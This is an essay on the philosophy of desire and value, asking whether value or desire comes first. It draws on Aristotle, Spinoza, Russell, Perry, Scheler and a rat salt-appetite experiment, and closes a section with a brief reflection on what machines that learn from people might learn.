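# Is value prior to desire, or desire prior to value? The question and what it means for machines that learn from people

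## What does it mean to ask whether value or desire comes first?

People tend to want what they think is good, and to think well of what they want. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether value explains desire or desire explains value. On a value-first view, people want things because the things are good, or at least seem good to them. On a desire-first view, things are good because people want them, or would want them under certain conditions. Some philosophers take a no-priority view, on which value and desire explain each other and neither can be understood without the other.

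Mara is on her sofa at midnight, watching short clips on her phone. She wants to keep watching, and she also wants to learn a piano piece. Only the piano piece seems to her worth doing, but right now she may want the next clip more than she wants anything to do with the piano.

It is natural to say that Mara wants to learn the piece because she sees something good in it, and harder to say that about the clips. But the order could also be reversed for the piece. Perhaps she just likes it, for no reason she could give, and liking it makes learning it look worthwhile.

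### Aristotle and Spinoza

Both ways of telling the story have a famous defender. Aristotle wrote in *Metaphysics* that desire follows opinion, and opinion does not follow desire, because thinking is the starting-point. He says this in Book XII, chapter 7, where he tries to explain how something could move the heavens without itself moving. He thought an object of desire could do that. A meal on a table, for example, brings a hungry man across the room but stays where it is. Aristotle also separated the apparent good, the object of appetite, from the real good, the primary object of rational wish. In his terms, the next clip is at most an apparent good for Mara, while learning the piece may be a real one. In both cases, how the thing strikes her comes before her wanting it.

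Spinoza reversed the order in *Ethics* (1677). He started from the claim that everything strives to persist in its own being, and that this striving is its essence. In a human being, taken as mind and body together, the striving is appetite, and desire is appetite of which the person is conscious. He concluded, in the note to proposition 9 of Part III, that we judge a thing good because we want it, and never the other way round. In *Spinoza's unorthodox metaphysics of the will*, Hübner reads him as holding that desire is not a response to goodness, real or apparent, and that the judgment that something is good is a further effect of the same striving.

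Wanting does not feel that way, and Spinoza offered an explanation. On his account, a man who builds a house has imagined the comforts of domestic life and so has an appetite to build. He does not know what caused the appetite, so he treats it as the first cause and calls it a purpose. People then say that he built the house for the sake of having somewhere to live, as if the purpose had brought the house about. Hübner traces this account to Spinoza's wider claim that nature contains no purposes. A reader who thinks that human beings, at least, act for ends will want further argument before giving up that view.

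Mara's case is hard for both Aristotle and Spinoza to explain. Aristotle has to explain how the next clip appears good to her even though she would deny that it is worth watching. Spinoza acknowledged such cases, writing that people in the grip of contrary emotions often "see the better and follow the worse". But if her good opinion of the piano comes from a desire, he has to say that she is caught between two desires, and that the one behind her opinion is weaker tonight.

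### The terms

Ordinary speech uses most of the relevant words loosely. Here they have the following meanings.

- Value is a thing's being good, or worth having, doing or protecting.
- Valuing is an attitude that a person has: taking something to be worth caring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* mentions being glad of a thing, respecting it, taking pleasure in it and protecting it as forms that valuing may take. If value-first views are right, a person can value something that has no value, much as a person can believe something false.
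- Desire is the state of wanting something, and "want" is a synonym. Philosophers disagree about what kind of state it is.
- An end is what a desire or an action is for. Aristotle noticed that "what it is for" can mean the being for whose good someone acts or the thing at which the action aims. "End" means the thing aimed at. Mara's end is to play the piece, even if she is learning it for her own good.
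- An impulse is an urge to act that needs no prior judgment or plan, such as hunger or thirst.

Valuing and desiring can differ in strength as well as in object. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held as a principle that anyone who judges it better to do one thing than another also wants to do it more. Yet the encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good* reports that he granted it seems obvious that we may think one thing better and want another more. Mara would describe her own position at midnight this way.

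A desire also has two sides. Its objective reference is its direction toward some object or end, such as the next clip or being able to play the piece. Its felt pull is the urge, tension or attraction that the person experiences. Steinberg (2025), in *Spinoza's Motivational Pluralism*, finds a similar pair in Spinoza's account of joy and sadness, each of which represents an object, its supposed cause, and also feels pleasant or painful. The two sides can vary separately. Mara's desire for the next clip pulls hard, though almost any clip would satisfy it, while her desire to learn the piece has a definite object but, at this hour, little pull. Whether the object or the pull is more basic is a separate question.

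### Three senses of "prior"

In the most general sense, facts of one kind are prior to facts of another if the second hold in virtue of the first. Wodak (2020), in *Who's on First?*, gives the example that a shape is a rectangle in virtue of having four sides and equal angles. His paper is about a different dispute, over whether value, reasons or something else is the basis of every other normative notion (every notion to do with what is good or what people ought to do). In that dispute, "values first" means that value comes before reasons and duties, which leaves open how value is related to desire. Wodak distinguishes such sweeping claims from local questions about how two particular things are related, and whether value or desire comes first is a local question. Whichever comes first may itself rest on something else, or neither may come first. Wodak's comparison is with belief and desire,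 which some theories of mind define together by the roles they play, without making either basic.

"Which comes first?" can then mean three things when someone asks it about value and desire.

The question may be a metaphysical one about what makes a thing good. Is learning the piece worth doing because Mara wants to do it, or would want to if she thought about it? Or is it worth doing for reasons that don't depend on what anyone wants?

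The question may be a psychological one, about what produces a desire or what the desire consists in. Steinberg illustrates the difference with a mug of coffee. When the coffee heats up, the rise in temperature just is the faster motion of its molecules, not a later effect of that motion. He thinks that Spinoza relates emotion to desire in the same way, so that the joyful idea of coffee, seen from the side of action, is the desire for coffee and not the cause of a separate desire. So a psychological claim of priority need not mean that one thing happens before another.

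The question may instead be epistemic, about what is evidence for what. Mara's sister might learn that the piece is worth hearing from seeing how badly Mara wants to play it. Or, knowing that the piece is lovely, she might guess that Mara will want to learn it. A thing is often evidence for what explains it, as smoke is evidence of the fire that produces it. So a philosopher who thinks that value explains desire can still treat desire as the best evidence of value that anyone has.

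Strictly speaking, Aristotle's and Spinoza's sentences are about the psychological order of opinion and desire, and neither states outright what makes a thing good. Aristotle's other remarks leave little doubt that he puts goodness before desire, since he speaks of what is desirable in itself. Spinoza's view is less clear. Steinberg argues that, for Spinoza, words such as "good" depend on desire in one way but not in another, which would explain why his readers have never agreed.

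The psychological and metaphysical answers can be opposite. The guise of the good is the thesis that whatever we desire we see as good in some way. In *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Orsi formulates it as the claim that a person can want something only "if and because" it seems good to that person in some respect. The "because" matters, since a follower of Spinoza could agree that whatever we want also seems good to us, but say that it seems good because we want it.

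Someone could accept Orsi's whole formula, including the "because", and still hold that things are good only because people desire them. The crude version of this view, on which a thing is good just because the person now wants it, is circular. Mara would want to learn the piece because it seemed to her that she already wanted to. A more careful version avoids the circle by saying that a thing is good if the person would want it after thinking calmly with all the facts in hand. Learning the piece can then seem to Mara like something she would want on reflection, and this can make her want it now. The desire being explained is her present one, whereas the goodness of learning the piece, if it has any, depends on the desire she would have on reflection.

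Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, may have held such a combination. Steinberg quotes him as saying that the object of every man's voluntary acts is "some Good to himselfe", and Hübner lists him beside Spinoza among those who put desire before goodness. If by a man's "good" Hobbes meant only whatever the man wants, the remark about voluntary acts is nearly trivial. Modern defenders of the guise of the good usually put value first. McCormack (2022) presents the view as presupposing that reasons for action depend on value, not on desires. This assumption often accompanies the psychological thesis, but Orsi's formula does not entail it.

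The reverse combination is also consistent. A pessimist might hold that some things are good whether or not anyone wants them, but that people's opinions about what is good only reflect what they want. Value would then come first metaphysically and desire psychologically, and Mara's high opinion of the piano would reflect her tastes but be poor evidence of the piano's value.

### Agreeing on the equivalence and not on the explanation

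Value-first and desire-first philosophers can agree about exactly which things are good. Suppose both accept that a thing is good exactly when people would desire it in suitable conditions. "Exactly when" works in both directions, but "because" works in only one, so the claim leaves open whether people would desire the thing because it is good or it is good because they would desire it. A sound thermometer reads thirty degrees exactly when the air is at thirty degrees, and the air's temperature explains the reading. A candidate wins an election exactly when she gets the most votes, and the votes explain her win. Value-first philosophers think desire in suitable conditions is something like the thermometer reading, while desire-first philosophers think it is something like the votes.

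Plato's *Euthyphro* contains the classic form of the problem. Euthyphro proposes that the holy is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is holy. Socrates then points out that something is a carried thing because somebody carries it, not the other way around. In the same way, a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. If being holy were simply being dear to the gods, then the gods, who love holy things because they are holy, would love them because they are dear to them, which reverses the order of explanation. So holiness must be something else, even if the gods love all holy things and nothing else.

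The argument depends on Euthyphro's answer. If he had insisted that the gods' love makes a thing pious, and that they love it for some reason other than its piety or for no reason, Socrates would have needed a different objection. The contemporary philosopher Crispin Wright calls this kind of disagreement the "Euthyphro Contrast". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes it, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious exactly when the gods love it, but disagree about whether being pious consists in being loved by them. Vogt puts the present-day question as whether value is independent of attitudes or conferred by them.

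Whether philosophers accept the equivalence depends partly on what "suitable" means. If it means only calm and well informed, a value-first philosopher may reject the equivalence, since calm and well-informed people might still want something worthless. If it means conditions in which people respond to things as the things deserve, nearly everyone can accept the equivalence, but the word "deserve" already brings in the idea of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of this second reading, on which a thing is valuable if and only if it is fitting to value it. That seems hard to deny, but philosophers who accept it still disagree about which side explains the other. Fitting-attitude theorists say that the thing is valuable because valuing it is fitting. Their critics reply that, according to common sense, valuing it is fitting because it is valuable. G. E. Moore,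 writing in 1903, thought that goodness could not be explained in terms of anything else. Subjectivists hope to explain value by plain facts about how people respond, without appealing to what is fitting. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes "sensibility theories", which deny that attitudes come first and accept a circle between value and response. The British philosopher David Wiggins similarly replied that we need not choose which comes first.

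### What a machine might learn

A machine that learns from people could learn what they want, what they value, or what is valuable. A program that recorded which clips Mara watched to the end and offered her more like them would be learning what she wants. To learn what she values, it would have to detect that she thinks the piano is worth an evening and the clips are not, although her behaviour at midnight suggests the opposite. To learn what is valuable, it would have to find out whether learning the piece really is worth doing.

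A machine that learned only what Mara wants could keep her watching until morning and perfectly meet the standard it was built for. A machine that learned what she values might still have more to learn about what is good, depending on whether things are good because people care about them.

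## Is a desire's object or its felt pull the more basic part of it?

Every desire is for something, and many desires also involve a felt pull toward it. If the pull is more basic, philosophers have to explain how a feeling comes to be about something, such as a glass of water. Those who take the object as more basic have to explain why having it in mind should move anyone to pursue it. The choice bears on whether value is prior to desire, because a desire that was only a feeling, like an itch, could hardly be a response to anything good in its object.

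### Desire as a feeling

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), described desire as the uneasiness a person feels when she lacks something she would enjoy. He came to think that this uneasiness, rather than the greatest good in view, moves the will. His drunkard knows that drink is ruining his health but still goes back to the tavern at the usual hour, because he is uneasy without it. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), classed the passions, including desire, as impressions, his word for vivid experiences such as sensations. He wrote that a man's anger no more refers to some further object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

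Mara's desire for another clip fits this picture fairly well. She is restless, she swipes, and the restlessness eases for half a minute. But she could describe the restlessness as fully as possible, including where in her body she feels it, how strong it is and how long it lasts, and a listener still wouldn't know whether she wants a clip, a cigarette or a phone call from her sister. Nobody can say which desire she has without saying what it is for, so the desire seems to be more than the feeling.

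Someone might reply that Mara's feeling was always an urge towards the next clip. That may well be true, but then the feeling already includes its object, and the account no longer starts from a mere inner impression.

A better reply is that one thing can have two descriptions. A doctor can describe sunburnt skin completely without mentioning the sun, but it is still sunburnt because the sun caused the burn. Likewise, an inner feeling might be a desire for water because of its relation to water, even though a full description of the feeling would not mention water. The objection therefore shows only that the feeling alone does not determine the desire's object, so some relation between the feeling and the world must do so.

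Locke's definition suggests that the object of a desire is the thing whose absence makes the person uneasy. But people are often made uneasy by the absence of something other than what they want. A toddler who has missed a nap is fretful from lack of sleep but wants a biscuit.

### Russell's account

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), tried to identify a desire's object by what ends the accompanying discomfort.

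Russell thought that common sense had the order backwards in saying that a person imagines rain, takes up the attitude of wanting it, and acts accordingly. He began with animals, since nobody can observe an animal's imagination. A hungry animal is restless, sniffs about, goes where it has often found food, eats, and then perhaps lies down. He called such a series a behaviour-cycle. Its movements tend to cause a certain result and continue until they do, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts them. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally bringing a spell of quiet. The animal desires that result for as long as the cycle lasts, and needs no idea of it to do so. Russell argued that a bird building its first nest cannot foresee the chicks, so an impulse must be driving it to each step.

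He thought discomfort starts the cycle in human beings, and he called the basic element in desire "a push, not a pull". He defined discomfort by its effects rather than by how it feels. On his definition, a sensation is uncomfortable if it sets off movements that tend to bring about some change in which the sensation stops. He left open whether it also has a distinctive felt quality.

An attraction of this account is that it explains how people can be wrong about what they want, since only experience can teach them what ends a discomfort. In one of Russell's examples, a jilted man has an impulse to take revenge, but his vanity will not let him admit it, and he decides that he wants to travel round the world. This mistaken belief produces a secondary desire to travel, which is real enough that he goes. The East disappoints him until he hears that someone has jilted the woman too, and then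 the tropical islands delight him. Most people know milder cases, such as a friend who thinks she wants to argue when she actually wants to eat.

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to the view that the object of a desire is whatever ends it. If a man wants to eat an apple and someone punches him in the stomach, taking away his appetite, this view implies that he wanted the punch.

Russell might have been expected to anticipate this objection. Griffin (2015) points out in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* that Russell had used much the same argument eight years earlier against the American philosopher William James. James held, roughly, that a man's idea of his dog amounts to knowledge if it leads him through a series of experiences to the dog. Russell imagined setting off for the next street to look for his dog and falling into a coal-cellar into which the dog had also fallen. He would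 have found the dog, but he wouldn't have known where it was. Griffin removes the dog from the cellar and applies the example to Russell's later theory of desire. The fall ends the search, so the theory implies that Russell wanted to fall into a coal-cellar.

The theory has two possible defences: accidents do not count as ending a cycle, and the movements must *tend* to cause the result. Looking for apples does not tend to end in a punch. But Griffin objects that one must identify cases of apple-seeking before one can work out what it tends to lead to. A man crossing a kitchen may be looking for an apple or his keys, or may just be bored, and his movements could be the same in each case. To sort the cases, Russell would need to know what the man wants, which is what the theory was supposed to establish. The clause about accidents has a similar fault, since what counts as an accident depends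 on which cycle was under way.

Baumann (2020), in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, thinks that part of the theory can be saved by distinguishing three things that can happen to a desire. It can simply cease. It can be satisfied, which means that the behaviour set off by the discomfort ends the desire with pleasure or relief. Or it can be fulfilled, which means that what the person wanted happens. The punch makes the desire cease without satisfying it. A falling branch that happens to rub someone's itchy elbow doesn't satisfy a desire either, because nothing the person did brought the relief.

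Even with this repair, a person can be satisfied without her desire being fulfilled. In Baumann's example, Annie wants a ham sandwich, gets a cheese one, and likes it better than she would have liked the ham. She is satisfied, but she has not got what she wanted. Russell could insist that she wanted cheese all along and that her mistaken belief gave her a secondary desire for ham. But that belief was about ham before she had eaten anything, so a thought supplies the object of at least secondary desires, which Russell considers common in human life.

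Baumann does link people's beliefs about their desires to their beliefs about satisfaction. "I want an apple, but it won't satisfy me in any way" is very odd to say. A rational person who believes that she wants something also expects that having it would satisfy her to some degree. But the object of her desire is still the thing itself, such as the apple, and not the satisfaction.

### Starting from the object

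Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher and psychologist, held that mental acts refer to objects. Someone who perceives must perceive something, so a description of the perceiving that omits its object is incomplete. On this view, we don't need to explain how a bare feeling acquires an object, because the mental state has one from the start.

The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in *The Object of Interest*, a chapter of his book *Realms of Value*, adopted this idea with two corrections. Brentano had said that the object exists "in" the act. Perry replied that the act does not settle whether the object exists, since a woman can long for a letter that nobody has written. He also denied that anyone can find the object just by looking inward. People asked what they are thinking about need time to answer, and they often fail. A person's words, gestures and behaviour together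 identify the object. So Perry can agree with Russell that people misread their own desires and that conduct is evidence of what they want, without equating the object with whatever ends the conduct.

Perry used "interest" as a general word for wanting, liking, hoping, fearing and avoiding, and he held that cognition gives an interest its object. He used "cognition" broadly, to include perceiving something or taking it to be so, as well as judging. A man loves his mother only if he takes somebody to be his mother. A sleepless patient wants a certain drug because she believes it is a cure. Perry thought that in all these forms of cognition, the person expects something and may turn out to be wrong.

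This explains how a desire can be for something that has not happened and may never happen. Perry compares looking for the object of an expectation in the present state of the person expecting it to looking for New York City in the timetable. Events can frustrate an interest just as they can contradict an expectation.

Perry argued against two rival views, both of which put the object at the end of the process. The first is that people want the satisfaction of their wanting. Hunger would then be an interest in appeasing hunger, which would itself be an interest in fulfilling that interest, and so on without end. Hunger has to be for food before there is anything to appease. The second view, close to Russell's, is that the object is the condition in which the activity comes to rest. Perry replied that by then the object has been achieved, and nobody is still trying to get it. A builder's project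 is to build a house, and once the house is up it is no longer something to be achieved. This is not entirely fair to Russell, who said that the animal desires the result while the cycle is still going on. Wittgenstein's objection is stronger. He pointed out that, on Russell's view, if someone wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away their appetite, the punch would be what they had wanted.

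Russell's nesting bird is a harder case for Perry. If cognition gives every interest its object, then the bird either expects something as it gathers twigs or has no interest in a nest. Whether an impulse can be directed at an end the creature has no idea of is a question for the study of impulses. Perry's account seems right for Mara, at least, since she could not want to play her piano piece without some idea of it.

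### What wanting adds to thinking

Mara can also think about the piece without wanting to play it. Perry describes several people who believe the same rumour of coming events. They all expect the same thing, but some hope it will happen, some dread it, and others wait out of curiosity. He says an interest is *for or against* what the person expects.

But "for" only names the difference, while the feeling-based picture was at least an attempt to explain it. Later philosophers have offered other explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from the ordinary signs that a woman called Nora wants tea: she tends to go and make some, she finds the thought of it pleasant, and she keeps thinking about it. It then asks which of these tendencies, if any, makes her state a desire.

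Michael Smith takes action to be basic, and holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The definition includes belief because otherwise a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The theory's main attraction is that it covers desires that currently produce neither action nor feeling. A person can want a mango and stay at home because the shop is too far away, and Mara can want to learn the piece although she feels no pull towards it at midnight. In both cases the person has the disposition, but something else outweighs it.

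Dennis Stampe gives a counterexample to the view that wanting something is being disposed to do what you think will produce it. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and the belief itself makes her serve that way. She therefore meets this definition of wanting a double fault, but she does not want one. Some philosophers respond that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce action. The player's belief does not have the function of causing double faults, so it is not a desire for one. This seems a good answer to Stampe, but it does not account for desires that no one could act on, such as wanting never to have been born. A defender of the theory can call these wishes rather than desires.

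Galen Strawson treats pleasure as the more basic part of desire. On his theory, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure at its seeming so and displeasure at its seeming not so. He asks us to imagine creatures that can feel but can never act. They would be pleased if the weather seemed fine and displeased if it seemed bad, and it would be natural to say that they wanted fine weather. Carolyn Morillo reached a related view through neuroscience. She argued that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine in the brain's reward system, and that these releases combine with belief to cause action, so pleasure plays the role of desire in causing action.

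Annie can serve as a counterexample here too. Baumann supposes that she gets the ham sandwich she wanted but takes no pleasure in it, is as hungry as before and wishes she hadn't bothered. Strawson could say that she was disposed to be pleased but something interfered, as good packing can keep a fragile glass from breaking in a fall. A more serious difficulty is that the desire seems to come before the pleasure. When a supporter is delighted that her team has won, it is natural to say that she is delighted because she wanted it to win. If wanting causes the delight, it cannot consist in the delight. This is a direct objection to Morillo, who identifies desires with episodes of pleasure. Strawson's appeal to dispositions is harder to refute in this way, but he still has to explain why the supporter is disposed to be pleased by this result and not the other.

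Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, takes learning to be the basic part of desire. To desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that makes a creature more likely to repeat what has led to a reward. When Mara hears a difficult bar come out right, her brain strengthens whatever led her fingers to play it that way. On Schroeder's theory, for her to want that sound is for it to have this effect. He argues that a single brain system, which releases dopamine, causes the action, the pleasure and some of the shifts in attention that people associate with desire. He thinks that the system itself carries out learning and that pleasure is one of its effects. Rats that have lost the system can still enjoy tastes, which supports him against Morillo.

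The theory implies that a creature unable by its nature to move or feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says most people will probably find this outlandish, since no one acquires the idea of desire by hearing about reward-based learning. This need not trouble Schroeder much, because no one acquires the idea of water by hearing about hydrogen either. But water was a substance people could point to. It is less clear that "desire" names whatever underlies Nora's behaviour and feelings, and so would still apply to a creature that has neither.

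All three definitions presuppose an object. Smith's agent has beliefs about how to bring *something* about, Strawson's takes pleasure in *something's* seeming to be so, and Schroeder's represents *something*. The definitions answer Perry's question about what it is to be for that thing, but they don't explain how a mind comes to represent it. The felt pull is one possible answer to Perry's question, and probably not the best, since Mara can want to learn the piece on an evening when she feels hardly any pull.

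### Does pleasure draw people on or follow success?

People might still be striving for pleasure, as hedonists hold. In *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving* (1941), the psychologist Karl Duncker contrasted hedonism with another traditional view, which he called hormism. On that view, pleasure comes when striving for something else goes well.

Duncker gave the best examples he could for both the hedonist and the hormist, and thought each side was right about its own. For the hedonist, he described a gourmet who works up an appetite in order to enjoy satisfying it, and a boy he knew who would stick one leg out of bed on a cold night because he so liked feeling it get warm again. His example for the hormist was an atheist who shoots a dictator knowing he will die for it and expecting no reward afterwards.

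His explanation depends on a close description of desire. A thirsty climber imagines drinking, and the imagined drink has a promise of pleasantness. She also feels drawn to make what she imagines real, and her present situation is usually unpleasant. The promise of pleasantness separates wanting strawberries from merely imagining them, since a person can picture their juiciness with indifference or even disgust.

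Duncker denied that this promise is itself a pleasure. On a walk, he asked a friend whether the thought of a plateful of strawberries was pleasant, and the friend said that it was actually pleasant. Duncker then asked whether he would rather have the thought or the strawberries. The friend wanted the strawberries, and would still have wanted them if only the poorer ones were left, as long as they were pleasant at all. Duncker concluded that no amount of anticipated pleasure equals even a small actual one, and that the two must be of different kinds. This doesn't quite follow, since the friend may have chosen the strawberries because he wanted fruit, without comparing amounts of pleasure. Duncker's other case, a traveller dying of thirst in the desert for whom the image of water is torture, is more persuasive, though he granted that the pain of thirst might be masking some slight pleasure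 in the image.

His argument about unpleasantness was stronger. Tightening one's belt can quiet hunger pangs but does not satisfy an appetite, and a person with nervous hunger may have the pangs without an appetite for any food. Wanting to be rid of the pangs is therefore a different desire from wanting a beefsteak, even when the same bodily state produces both. Someone who is certain of getting what she wants may also look forward to it with nothing but pleasure. These points count against Locke, who held that desire was uneasiness, and Russell, who thought that discomfort sets desire in motion.

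Duncker thought that whether pleasure comes first depends on the kind of enjoyment. When a person is short of food, the bodily need makes eating pleasant but does not itself aim at pleasure, so the hormist is right about the need. The desire that grows out of the need does aim at a pleasant experience, and the steak is a means to it. Love and devotion do not aim at pleasure. A mother is glad when her child does well, but she does not want the child to do well in order to be glad. If she did, Duncker thought, she would damage the love on which the gladness depends. He placed enjoyments on a scale between these two extremes and suspected that philosophers kept disagreeing because each side had different examples in mind.

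Duncker's evidence was mostly careful observation of himself and a few acquaintances, and he acknowledged that he made little use of laboratory findings. A hedonist can still claim that a mother who wants her child to be happy is after her own gladness without knowing it. Duncker replied that the hedonist would then have to explain why people readily call wine a means to pleasure but are unwilling to say the same of a child's happiness. He also observed that pleasantness never occurs alone. No one can attend to the pleasantness of wine while ignoring its flavour, so even someone who seeks pleasure has to want some particular experience.

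### From the object to its value

There is a good case, then, that a desire's object is more basic to it than its felt pull. This doesn't show that something good in the object is basic, as a value-first philosopher might hope. Fear has an object too, and nobody infers that what people fear is good. Perry's rumour raises the same problem for desire, because some people hope for the same event that others dread. To bring in value, the philosopher would have to add that people want things because they seem good, or that a desire is itself a way of seeing something as good, and both claims need separate arguments.

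Perry himself held the opposite view, that a thing acquires value by being an object of interest. If he was right, Mara has to have the piece in mind before she can want to play it, and its value comes from her wanting it or somebody else's interest in it.

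## Do impulses anticipate their ends before anyone judges them good?

A newborn baby turns towards a touch on the cheek and begins to suck before it has tasted milk. A thirsty man goes to the tap without first concluding that water would do him good. Hunger and thirst seem to direct people towards food and drink before they have judged these things good. This could be called "natural anticipation", though that is not an established term.

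If impulses do work this way and an opinion has to be a judgment, Aristotle's claim that desire follows opinion is wrong about impulses. But Spinoza could still be wrong too, because the baby's impulse might itself be a primitive way of detecting that milk is good.

"Anticipation" also has weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest, an impulse merely fits its end, as sucking tends to bring milk whatever the baby feels. In a stronger sense, the end attracts the creature, as the smell of milk draws the baby. In the strongest, the creature expects something and has some idea of what is coming. A young sunflower turning with the sun presumably anticipates only in the weakest sense, because it neither feels drawn to the sun nor expects anything.

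### Instinct without foresight

On Perry's account, a bird that wants a nest must expect something. James left expectation out in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he reported the usual definition of instinct as acting to produce certain ends "without foresight of the ends" and without having learned how. A cat chases a mouse because the sight of it running sets off the chase, not because the cat has any notion of staying alive. James took another example from G. H. Schneider, who divided a hamster's storing of corn into three impulses, none of which is an impulse to have food for later: the hamster picks up an ear of corn when it sees one, hurries home when its cheek pouches are full, and empties them when it sees the store.

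James thought that animals care about what they do. He imagined that a broody hen finds a nestful of eggs fascinating and precious, and would think it monstrous that any creature could feel otherwise. He thought people are much the same at dinner, since they eat because the food tastes good and almost never because it is useful. A value-first philosopher may say that the eggs seem good to the hen. But she has no idea that sitting on them will produce chicks, so the useful result of her sitting doesn't yet seem good to her.

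That changes with experience. A hen that has already hatched a brood presumably expects chicks when she sits on her second nest, and James thought this would encourage her. A rat that remembers escaping from a trap has an expectation that works against its impulse to take the bait. But an insect that never sees its eggs hatch has to lay them blindly all its life.

James classed instinctive actions as reflexes. The British psychologist William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, thought a reflex was too simple a model. He argued that an obstacle stops a merely mechanical process but makes an animal try harder. The animal stops only when it achieves its end, a stronger impulse takes over, or it is exhausted. McDougall inferred that even an instinctive action involves perceiving a thing, having some feeling about it, and striving towards it or away from it.

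McDougall's disagreement with James is smaller than it looks. He described a mason-wasp that lays its egg in a mud nest, packs the nest with paralysed caterpillars and seals it up, and he agreed that the wasp can have no idea of what its young will need. He thought the striving itself was directed towards an end, though most animals experience it only as a craving or an uneasy sense of want. An animal's persistence is weak evidence of such striving. If someone opens a window in winter, the boiler runs for longer and stops when the room reaches the temperature on the thermostat, yet nobody thinks the heating strives. McDougall also relied on the analogy with human experience and on visible signs of emotion, which are more convincing in a dog than in a wasp.

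He also made a suggestion about hunger that fits later experiments well. He thought that some instincts respond to their objects only while a certain bodily state lasts. Hunger would then put a man into a state in which the smell of bread stops him in the street, though he would walk past it after lunch, without the hunger itself singling out bread or anything else.

### Scheler on value before picture

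The German philosopher Max Scheler thought that people can feel the value of what draws them before they can picture the thing itself. Drozdek (2013), in *Scheler*, traces the steps of this account through Scheler's main work on ethics, published in two parts in 1913 and 1916.

An impulse begins as a stirring that rises up in a person without a goal. Suppose Tomas is at home on a Sunday and grows restless. Soon he wants to get out of the flat, though not to go anywhere in particular. Scheler allowed that an urge away from something may find its goal only along the way. Tomas's urge then takes a definite direction. He is drawn to friendliness, to being among people who are glad to see him, but he has nobody in mind. He pictures his cousin's kitchen only after that.

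Scheler called what Tomas is drawn to the *goal* of his striving and reserved the word *purpose* for the will. If Tomas decides to go to his cousin's, the goal he has pictured becomes a purpose, something he intends to bring about. The purpose depends on the goal, but Tomas could have had the goal and still stayed at home.

Scheler gives similar examples. A person can be ready to make a sacrifice, or feel kindly towards people, before picturing any particular sacrifice or person. She first grasps the value by feeling it, and the value determines what she pictures. Someone who sets out to feed a hungry neighbour feels the value of satisfying that hunger, and the striving rests on this feeling. Scheler thought that the feeling does not depend on the striving, because people can also feel a value without striving for anything.

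The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* explains Scheler's view by comparing value to colour. We "see" the beauty of a painting much as we see its colours, and an object has value for us before we perceive it or know what it is. People don't create the values they feel, and Scheler said that the value of friendship is unaffected if a friend turns out to be false. So he puts value before desire both metaphysically and psychologically. Unlike Aristotle, he doesn't rely on opinion or judgment to do this, because he thought that reason is blind to values. He would therefore expect to find natural anticipation.

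A goalless stirring would not count against Scheler, since he allows for it. But people often seem to picture a thing before they want it, and that would count against him. Mara's sister, for example, sees a photograph of a lemon tart and only then begins to want one. Scheler believed that things of positive value stand out in our attention, so he could say that she noticed the photograph because she had already felt the tart's value. If he said this about every such case, no description of experience could count against him, and he would need some independent sign that the value comes first. Other counterexamples would be a person who felt strongly drawn to a definite thing but found no value in it, or a creature that derived a thing's value from a memory it already had of that thing.

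### Rats that had never needed salt

Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium, so experimenters can give them a need they have never had. In 1936 Curt Richter reported that rats without adrenal glands, which lose sodium, immediately began to drink more salt solution than water. But these rats could taste the salt, and may have discovered as they drank that it was now pleasant. Later experimenters used cues instead. Rats short of sodium drank more of an almond or banana flavour they had tasted with salt, and more often pressed a lever that had delivered salt.

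Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a new need could make rats approach a cue they had learned to avoid.

Twelve female rats were trained with three metal levers. When the first lever came out of the wall, with a sound such as a tone, a tube delivered a nine per cent salt solution into the rat's mouth. This is about three times as salty as seawater, and rats gape in disgust at it. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a pleasant sugar solution, and a third came before nothing. Over at least fifty pairings of levers and tastes, the rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared.

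One night the experimenters gave the rats two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. The next day they showed the rats the levers again, without salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Every time they had tasted salt that strong, it had disgusted them. They still hardly approached the lever that predicted nothing, and the sugar lever became no more attractive than before, so the drugs had not simply made the rats keener on levers in general.

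The rats got the salt solution itself only later that day. They responded to it with licking and other signs of enjoyment at forty times the level of any earlier day. Their attraction to the lever did not rise further, which suggests that tasting the salt added little to it. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats began to avoid the lever again, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

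The rats were therefore attracted to the lever before they had ever experienced strong salt as good. But they had tasted it during training, when they learned that the lever signaled it, and Robinson and Berridge think the new bodily state gave this remembered taste a positive value. On this account the memory comes first and the value is derived from it, which is the reverse of Scheler's order. A follower of Scheler could fairly reply that Scheler was describing what a person is conscious of, and that a brain may use memories nobody is aware of. But anyone who makes that reply can't also claim the rats as evidence for Scheler's view.

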